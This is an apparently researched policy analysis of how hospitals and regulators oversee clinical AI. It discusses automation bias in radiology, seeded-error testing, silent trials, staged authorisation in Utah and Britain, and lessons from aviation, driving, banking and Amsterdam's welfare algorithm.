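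Seeing the AI's answer first does not always make reviewers worse at catching its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first reading by either AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the mistake, because the second readers were suspicious of the software. That suspicion also led them to dismiss a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Because of these dismissals and the AI's more frequent false alarms, final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8%) than with a colleague (85.0%).

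Confidence displays have the most encouraging recent result. In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score, along with a traffic light and a number rating the accuracy of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so they worked like a second opinion. A model that displays only its own confidence might help much less, because it can be confidently wrong. The physicians who saw the benchmark score also saw the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects.

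Showing overseers alternative answers looks less promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The Pakistani trial suggests that training alone is weak protection, though it had no untrained group for comparison. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* also reports that "cognitive forcing", which prompts people to stop and question their first idea, did not reduce diagnostic errors in a trial of medical students. RSNA reports that Dratsch has suggested making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. That may help, but it could also push them to recall more healthy women to protect themselves.

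Practice on known cases is a more promising way to help people catch rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Detection improved only with bursts of searching in which targets were common and people got feedback, but these also increased false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). In 2026, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues scattered known targets among the ordinary ones. Their 102 students found more of the rare targets and raised no more false alarms, but the benefit mostly applied to targets that resembled the ones inserted. If a hospital inserted only cancers that appear as white specks of calcium, its radiologists might get better at finding those but not other tumours. The students were looking for the letter T, so the method still needs testing on mammograms.

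### Seeding errors in live care

Seeding test cases in live work is the only one of these tests that measures what radiologists do when they do not expect a test, but it can harm patients if the hospital does it carelessly. Changing the software's answer for a real woman is unacceptable, because a radiologist who fails to notice could send her home with cancer. Adding an artificial tumour to her mammogram, as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of bags, could lead to a needless biopsy or distract the radiologist from a real tumour.

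The safe method is to insert a complete old examination under a fictitious name. Evans and colleagues did this with approval from the hospital's ethics board and written consent from the radiologists. They removed identifying details from the images and blocked the cases from official reporting. A radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report then learned that the case was not real. Without this step, staff might try to call back a woman who does not exist or spend time looking for her records.

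The burden on other patients is small. If each of the six radiologists reads 3,333 examinations a year, 50 seeded cases would make up 1.5% of each radiologist's work and take under an hour. A greater risk is that radiologists become so alert that they recall more healthy women, as the false alarms in Wolfe's experiment suggest. The hospital should track its recall rate from the start of seeding and stop seeding if the rate exceeds a preset limit. It should also remind radiologists to treat every suspicious image as real, since someone who expects tests could dismiss a real cancer as a test.

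Radiologists should know that seeding takes place, but not when. They should also know who sees their results. If managers use individual scores to decide pay or dismissal, staff have a reason to warn each other about seeded cases and to recall any patient they are unsure about. It is better to show individual scores only to the radiologist and a clinical lead, who can arrange training or take the radiologist off oversight duty if patients are at risk. The hospital would publish the team's overall score.

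Green's objection about blame applies here too. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that human oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. Seeding could make this worse if a hospital blamed its radiologists for every low score. But it also gives radiologists evidence they otherwise lack. A team that catches 85% of seeded errors in short sessions and 60% in long ones can use those figures to demand shorter sessions.

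## Moving from silent trial to routine use

Even if every radiologist passes the seeded-error test, the software may fail on the hospital's own machines and patients. A hospital can limit the harm by introducing the software in steps: a silent trial, a supervised period in which radiologists still read everything, less review once results meet preset limits, and monitoring with rules for stopping. A British commission wants to build similar steps into the authorisation of medical AI, and Utah is already trying them on software that renews prescriptions.

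### From silent trial to less review

A silent trial can expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases. This failing version had not influenced any infant's treatment. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

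The hospital should freeze the software before the trial so that it tests only one version. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to record, including missing data, delays, results by patient group and how often the model is used on patients it was not built for. At the hospital that screens 20,000 women a year, three months would provide 5,000 examinations, and the software should flag about 275 of them. If three manufacturers' machines each supply a third of the images, each should produce about 92 flags, and a count of 180 from one of them would be a clear sign of a problem.

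The same three months would include only about 30 cancers. If the software flagged 27 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 74% to 97%, so the trial can rule out a gross failure but cannot prove that the software is good. The trial also does not show how radiologists will react to the output.

A silent trial also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that hiding a model's predictions complicates informed consent, because the hospital may hold information that could help a patient. For example, breast-screening software might flag a cancer that both radiologists missed. The hospital could have a separate radiologist review the strongest alerts after the normal decision is final. The trial would no longer be completely silent, but the hospital could still compare the software with the original readings.

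During the supervised period, radiologists see the output and act on it. A hospital that normally uses two radiologists should keep both, so that no woman gets less attention than before. Keeping both means about 667 hours of reading a year and no savings, which managers need to know before they sign the contract.

| Step | What the hospital measures | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, 3 months | Unreadable images, delays, flags by machine, cancers missed | Over 1% of images unreadable; 8 or more of 30 cancers missed |
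| Full review, at least 12 months | Errors caught, correct results overruled, recalls, reading time | Recalls above the agreed limit; radiologists often abandon correct first opinions |
| Decision to reduce review | Cancers among unflagged examinations, after follow-up | The miss rate could plausibly exceed 1 per 1,000 |
| Routine use | Weekly flags, cancers missed, cancers between screenings, effect of each update | Any preset limit crossed |

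These limits are illustrative. Under the rule of eight missed cancers, software with 90% sensitivity would wrongly fail in less than 1% of trials, and software with 70% sensitivity would correctly fail in about 72%.

Deciding when to reduce review takes the most evidence. In the earlier example, radiologists find 12 cancers a year among 18,898 unflagged examinations, or 0.63 per 1,000. Because of chance, the true rate could be as high as 1.03 per 1,000, so one year of results from one hospital would narrowly fail to meet the limit in the table. Two years with the same results would meet it. Hospitals that pooled their data could decide sooner, but they would still have to wait until the cancers that radiologists also missed came to light.

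### Monitoring and stopping

After launch, some faults are much harder to notice than others. The hospital screens about 385 women a week, and the software should flag 21 of them. If an update doubled the false alarms, the count would rise to about 40, and staff would notice within a week. If sensitivity instead fell from 90% to 70%, the software would flag about one fewer woman every two weeks, which nobody would notice in the weekly count.

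The hospital can detect a loss of sensitivity only if it knows which cancers the software missed. While radiologists read every examination, they find many of these cancers, and the hospital can apply the rule of eight in 30 every quarter. Once they stop reading unflagged examinations, the hospital loses this measurement. It then has to wait for missed cancers to appear through symptoms or at the next screening, which makes it harder to discover that reducing review was a mistake.

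A group of hospitals could get around this by having one of them continue to read every image. That hospital would supply a running estimate for the whole group, provided its machines and patients resemble the others'. After every update, each hospital should also rerun the AI on a fixed set of images from its own confirmed cancer cases. This would immediately show whether the new version misses cancers that the old one found, but it can't detect whether a new X-ray machine has made current images harder to read.

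The rules for stopping should name the person who suspends the software, and that person shouldn't need a committee's approval. If the hospital writes the rules only after a bad quarter, it will be tempted to explain the result away.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, the American company Doctronic has used AI to process prescription renewals in Utah. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The service cannot issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs.

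*Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the three phases the state planned. In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. The company must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

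Accounts of the numbers differ. Healthesystems says phase one covers the first 250 patients and phase two reviews every decision for the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic counts 250 requests in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The phase two difference matters because, if 1% of renewals were unsafe, a sample of 100 from 1,000 would miss all of them 37% of the time.

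Seven months after the start, the pilot was still in phase one. Results from the first five months look good at first sight. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

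The 97% figure is biased upward because the second review could only raise it. Nobody asked a second physician to recheck the renewals that the first had approved. If a second physician had objected to 9% of those, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the recommendations. The reviewers were also the company's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and the reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change would probably also lead the AI to approve some requests it was right to refer, so the company should then have to restart the count of reviewed cases.

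In a second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows review to fall to a monthly random sample only after physicians have agreed with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's results, whether 91% or 97%, would not meet the first threshold.

Such criteria are clear and hard to dispute afterwards, but they suit only some tasks. In breast screening, for example, a program that labelled every mammogram "no cancer" would match the final diagnosis 99.4% of the time and would pass both tests about nine times in ten. Criteria for rare conditions have to include a separate count of missed cases.

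Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, according to data the company gave the state. That is under 26%, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal, perhaps because many patients give up or are found ineligible before it makes a recommendation. The company also reports no adverse events, but with at most 600 completed renewals, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200, and some harms from a wrong renewal take months to appear.

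In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The comparison with physicians does not address this second concern, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor who met the patient might have noticed that the medicine was no longer suitable.

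About three months in, the state reported no serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated disagreements between the AI and its physicians as minor to moderate risk at worst, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also acknowledges that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, since most measurements of benefit were planned for later phases. By October the programme had nevertheless grown to four companies, and two large health systems had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

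### Britain's plan for learner plates

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation for new models. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the supervised first stage to a learner driver's L-plates.

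Only some hospitals could take part. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission suggests partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Health departments would develop a "readiness toolbox" that hospitals use to assess their own governance and risk controls. Hospitals would also share their methods in return for access to a collection of other hospitals' practices. Self-assessment is a weak entry test, because a hospital short of radiologists has a strong reason to judge itself ready. The MHRA could also ask for a measured result, such as the radiologists' scores on seeded errors.

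The commission also wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities, set out in contracts between manufacturers and hospitals, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after launch. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, from England's patient safety investigator, supports this approach. Shared responsibility works only if each task has one accountable party. For the mammography software, the contract could require the company to announce every update and the hospital to retest the software on its fixed set of cancers within a week. The hospital would also have to send back diagnoses, which the company needs to calculate sensitivity.

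The commission recommends continuous monitoring after launch, regular performance reports, and a way for manufacturers to report that a product is getting worse. The public would be able to search for safety information about individual devices, and manufacturers that broke the law could face fines. The commission also questions letting makers of much medical software declare their own products low-risk.

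On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) shows that it has put much less in place.

| Recommendation | Government's commitment |
|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | To explore new pathways |
| Rules for devices that change after approval | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
| Which software counts as a device, and in which risk class | Consultation to begin in 2027 |
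| Monitoring after launch | Tests with selected companies in the AI Airlock |
| All 44 recommendations | Timetable and responsibilities by spring 2027 |

The AI Airlock is a programme in which companies and regulators try out methods on real products. It predates the commission's report, but its third phase, which opened for applications on the day of the response, focuses on monitoring. The government has funded the programme for three more years. On 23 November the MHRA and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, opened a similar programme for mental health technology (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

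These programmes may produce useful methods, but they give hospitals no new route to a product under staged authorisation and the regulator no new power to issue fines. Funding is also uncertain. Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to use during 2026, and argues that this will benefit patients only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

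### What hospitals do now

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with healthy finances and those that built their own models were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals may be more exposed to models that nobody has checked locally.

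A later federal analysis of 2024 data found better results. About seven in ten hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, roughly four in five reported checking accuracy and monitoring the models after launch, and about three quarters reported checking for bias. Part of the apparent improvement may come from differences in how the two analyses counted a check. Both also rely on self-reported data, so a hospital could report monitoring its model after looking at a vendor's dashboard only once.

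*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. According to Yesil, nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how they chose the studies.

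Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than the finding supports. The review is better evidence of a gap in the research than of a complete absence of continuing oversight in hospitals. A study that does not mention such oversight may have ended before launch or not reported it. Even if the 12 studies covered a random sample of deployments and none had continuing oversight, up to 22% of all deployments could still have it.

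*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review from 2026, supports this more cautious reading. It found many papers calling for clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do any of this in routine practice. It also cites a review that found no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Monitoring the software is not enough if the doctors who are supposed to correct it lose skill. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that this could happen. It examined four centres that began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors there then performed colonoscopies with or without AI, depending on the date.

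The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is large, but the study cannot show that AI caused it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. The strongest reason for doubt is that the detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Loss of skill would not easily explain this unless the AI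 was of little help.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had become used to having a second check. Either way, the result is the same for patients examined on those days, but the remedy would be different, since attention might return faster than skill.

The finding is still a good reason for a hospital to test its own radiologists. Before launch, it can record how many cancers each radiologist finds without the software. After launch, it can schedule regular sessions without the software and repeat the test every year. A hospital that relies on radiologists to take over when the software fails needs to know that they still can. Radiologists in training need separate attention because they may never learn to find cancers without the software if they have no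 chance to practise.

### Staged release or full proof first

The alternative to staged release is to require proof of benefit before any routine use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes this for AI that helps choose heart drugs, with a randomised trial after the silent trial and the first studies with clinicians. The MASAI trial in breast screening shows that such a trial is possible, but it needed more than 100,000 women and about two years of follow-up for each of them. Even then, it could not rule out a rise in interval cancers, and the manufacturer had a newer version of the AI by the time the results came out.

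By the time a product is fully proven, therefore, hospitals often no longer buy it. Waiting for full proof also harms patients if the software is good, because radiologists miss cancers that it would have found.

Staged release limits the number of patients a faulty product can affect. Suppose a fault raises the share of cancers that the software misses from 10% to 30%. At one hospital with 120 cancers a year, the software would miss 24 more each year, and radiologists would catch many of them during full review. At 100 such hospitals it would miss 2,400 more, although the hospitals would notice the fault sooner if they pooled their results.

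The evidence needed before the first stage of routine use depends on what that stage takes away from patients. If the software is used alongside two radiologists, the main risk is needless recalls. If it replaces one of them from the start, women lose a safeguard before anyone knows whether the replacement works. A regulator could reasonably allow the software as an addition on modest evidence, but require a randomised trial, or something close to it, before it replaces a radiologist.

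In Utah, patients carry much of the risk. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah's patients choose the service and know they are using AI, but a woman who attends screening usually has no say in which software is used or what stage of authorisation it has reached. The hospital should therefore tell her about both and offer a reading without the software.

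The British commission recommends that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. That may not be enough under staged authorisation, because a woman whose cancer the software missed would have to show that someone fell below the standard, even though everyone may have followed the rules of the trial period. The company gains earlier sales and evidence for its full authorisation, so the fairest arrangement would be for it to pay into a fund that compensates such patients without requiring proof of fault.

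A temporary permission can also become permanent if nobody has a reason to end it. Utah's contract with Doctronic runs for 12 months, so the state must make a new decision for the service to continue. A staged authorisation for the mammography software should likewise lapse on a fixed date unless the company has delivered the agreed evidence. Hospitals would need several months' notice of that date, because by then they may no longer have the radiologists who used to do the second reading.

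## How aviation, driving, banking and welfare handle the same tasks

Aviation regulators make developers define the conditions in which an AI system will operate, then judge its data against that definition. Large American banks have had independent staff check their models since 2011. Experience with automated driving has shown that people are bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails. Amsterdam's welfare office removed one bias from a model, then found another in real use. Hospitals can copy some of these methods, although a missed cancer is much harder to notice than a crash.

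### Data and human authority in aviation

Aircraft fall under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Articles 10 and 14 apply to them only through aviation law. The Commission has proposed the same arrangement for medical devices. The Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but the act sets no deadline.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would link these general requirements to existing aviation rules. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference in September, listed only the first proposal. So more than two years after the AI Act entered into force, aviation still had no binding version of the Act's requirements on data and oversight. Medical devices could face a similar wait if they move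 to Section B without a deadline.

In the meantime, developers can work from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. For a system that finds runways in camera images, the developer first defines the operating domain, such as the altitudes, weather and times of day in which the system has to work. For the AI component, the developer then defines a more detailed "operational design domain", which might add image brightness and blur caused by vibration. This definition determines the data requirements, which cover relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the test data.

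A developer can check completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the data in each. For the mammography software, four age bands, four density classes and three machine manufacturers would give 48 cells. The 240 cancers in the test data would average five per cell, and some cells would probably have none. The developer checks representativeness separately, using statistical tests to compare the data with the distribution expected in operation.

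*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies both checks to simulated flight data. Engineers who find an empty cell can fill it by simulating more encounters between aircraft. The mammography company can't fill its gaps as easily, because the appearance of an early tumour doesn't follow well-understood physics the way the paths of two aircraft do. EASA also warns that simple parameters may not describe images in enough detail, since nobody can list every possible background.

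EASA grades systems by how much authority people keep. The last column below applies its scheme to mammography by analogy.

| Level | Division of work | Nearest case in mammography |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI supplies information; a person decides and acts | Software marks suspicious areas |
| 1B | AI helps to choose an action; a person decides and acts | Software suggests whether to recall a woman |
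| 2A | AI carries out predefined tasks; a person oversees them and can override any of them | Software files normal results while a radiologist watches and can reverse each one |
| 2B | AI and a person share a goal and redistribute tasks as they work | No close equivalent |
| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person monitors remotely | Software clears examinations while a radiologist monitors from elsewhere |
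| 3B | AI decides and acts without supervision | Software clears examinations that nobody sees |

A hospital can use the same software at two of these levels at once. If a radiologist reviews only flagged examinations, the software works at Level 1 for the 1,102 women it flags each year and at Level 3B for the other 18,898. The 2024 guidance does not cover Level 3. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft that does, and took comments until 12 August. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should not have even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

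EASA also limits what AI may do at first, even under close human oversight. The 2024 guidance rules out AI components in the two most critical classes of aircraft function, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and systems that keep learning in operation. Medical device law requires stricter assessment of riskier software but has no comparable temporary ban. A hospital could impose its own by not letting new software clear examinations alone, whatever its test results.

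The aviation industry's AI standard is taking longer than planned. Two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on it in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled data before use and then stay fixed, and that excludes the most critical functions. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. In air traffic management, the 2025 draft would allow AI in functions one class more critical than EASA's 2024 guidance accepts.

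The standard will also leave out human factors, which a separate report is meant to cover. A developer could therefore follow the whole standard without testing whether a pilot notices the system's mistakes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, objects to the draft for a different reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, but it also expects the data to cover the whole range of valid inputs. This is much the same dispute as whether to audit medical data or test the product, and the FAA also wants some of each.

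The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The company chose this function because the pilot makes the decision and an error would have minor consequences. Bezzecchi and two colleagues present the case as proof that existing procedures can handle AI, but one of the three works for Collins, and a case involving a low-risk advisory system is weak evidence that the procedures can handle more dangerous ones.

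Aviation has learned more about human oversight from older automation than from AI. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. European airline pilots take a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator that can reproduce emergencies. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask whether the role a developer gives to people is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

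### Data rules and failed supervision on the road

Car makers also start from a defined set of operating conditions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements, refine their definition of the inputs the AI will receive, and build an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence shows the system is safe enough. BSI has published a worked example for software that recognises traffic signs.

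*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies the specification to every stage of a dataset's life, from collection and labelling to curation and maintenance, and looks for hazards that gaps in the data could cause. The mammography company could also start from a harm. Lobular breast cancers, for example, often form no distinct lump and are easy to miss on a mammogram. An auditor who checked whether the data contained enough of them would find a gap that comparing age bands would not reveal.

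The method needs a precise definition of the operating conditions. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, developers often lack one, so it is unclear whether their datasets adequately represent real roads.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules focuses more on the finished vehicle. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It also adopted a parallel text for countries that use a different approval system. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). They must also monitor their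 vehicles after launch and report the findings. The regulation cannot take effect until at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so it was not yet in force in early December.

The test cars and driver-assistance systems that preceded driverless cars depended on an attentive driver. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and so failed to predict her path.

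The operator in the driving seat was supposed to catch such errors but was looking at a phone. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera that filmed operators. Investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, which is the kind of outcome Green warned about.

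Tesla's Autopilot puts ordinary drivers in a similar role. It steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay attentive and take over when necessary. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added warnings and controls.

The American road safety regulator closed its investigation the following April, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash. The regulator immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one third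 responsible for a death in a 2019 Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

Both companies relied on a person to correct rare errors without making sure the person was watching. A hospital can check reading times in its logs, which is the nearest equivalent to a camera on the driver. But a radiologist can look at an image for 40 seconds and still accept a wrong answer, so the hospital also needs the seeded errors.

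### Independent validation in banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as lending and measuring risk. They told banks to assign validation to people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. The validators needed enough expertise to challenge the developers and enough authority to make them change the model. They had to examine its design, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

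Under the guidance, developers also had to rigorously assess the quality and relevance of their data, show that the data suited the model, and identify and justify any proxies. If an American health system had applied the rule on proxies to software that used patients' costs to predict their needs, it would have had to justify that choice, which disadvantaged Black patients.

Independent validators can still fail. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in London. A new model had made the risk look smaller, partly because a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank's own inquiry found that its model reviewers were under pressure to finish quickly and that this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws. A hospital department that has already announced its new software could put the same pressure on whoever runs the silent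 trial.

Regulators replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The regulators also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports.

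A summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes independent challenge, documentation and oversight of outside suppliers as requirements that remain in the new text. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which issued the guidance jointly with the other two regulators, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Banks may keep validating their models anyway, because a bad credit model loses them money, but a hospital has less financial reason to look for cancers that its software missed.

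Banks also commonly measure human judgement by tracking how often loan officers overrule a credit score and how those loans turn out. When an officer approves someone the model would have rejected, the bank learns whether that person repays, but when an officer rejects someone the model would have approved, the bank usually never learns whether they would have repaid. Screening has the same gap for women who are not recalled.

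### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Netherlands had reason to be careful with welfare algorithms, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many with foreign backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. From 2021, Amsterdam tried to build a fair system, Smart Check, to decide which social assistance applications needed further investigation. The city let Pulitzer Center grantees from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* examine several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

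According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and an employee of the enforcement department checked its results. The historical data came from about 3,400 past investigations. This was already a weakness, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city had no comparable evidence about people they had not investigated.

Mark reports in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the model's first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others, even though none of its 15 data points was a sensitive characteristic. Other details in an application can correlate with nationality or sex. The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Before the pilot, the city analysed bias by characteristics such as age, country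 of birth and nationality. Its entry in the register listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach.

In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. 1619 Education reports that bias against women in the pilot contributed to the city's decision to scrap the system. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications that needed correction, but the pilot did neither.

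It is hard to know why the bias changed. The applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, or the correction for nationality may have moved errors onto other groups. Chance may also have contributed, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates between groups. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 women and 60 of the 800 men. That would be a third more women than men, but chance could still explain the gap.

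Critics can reasonably cite Smart Check as evidence against using such models in welfare at all, since a careful city with expert help could not make one fair. It is also one of the better examples of staged deployment, because Amsterdam measured errors by group on live cases and stopped when the results were bad. New York's hiring law does not require employers to do this. The human check did not solve the problem, because an employee could clear a wrongly flagged applicant only after the extra scrutiny had begun. A needless recall in breast screening harms a woman in the same way, even if a later test shows that she is healthy.

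### What hospitals can copy

The most useful idea for medicine to borrow is probably a written operating domain. For the mammography software, it would list the permitted machines, their software versions and image settings, the women's age range, and whether the system can read breasts with implants. The software could check most of these details itself and withhold its result when an image falls outside the domain. EASA expects developers to build in similar monitoring for aircraft.

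However, the domain's definition cannot cover every way patients differ. An aircraft certified in Europe is subject to much the same physics in Lisbon and Helsinki, but two hospitals may differ in how common cancer is, how dense women's breasts are and how radiologists make decisions. A single central approval is therefore weaker evidence for medical software than for an aircraft system, and each hospital still needs its own silent trial.

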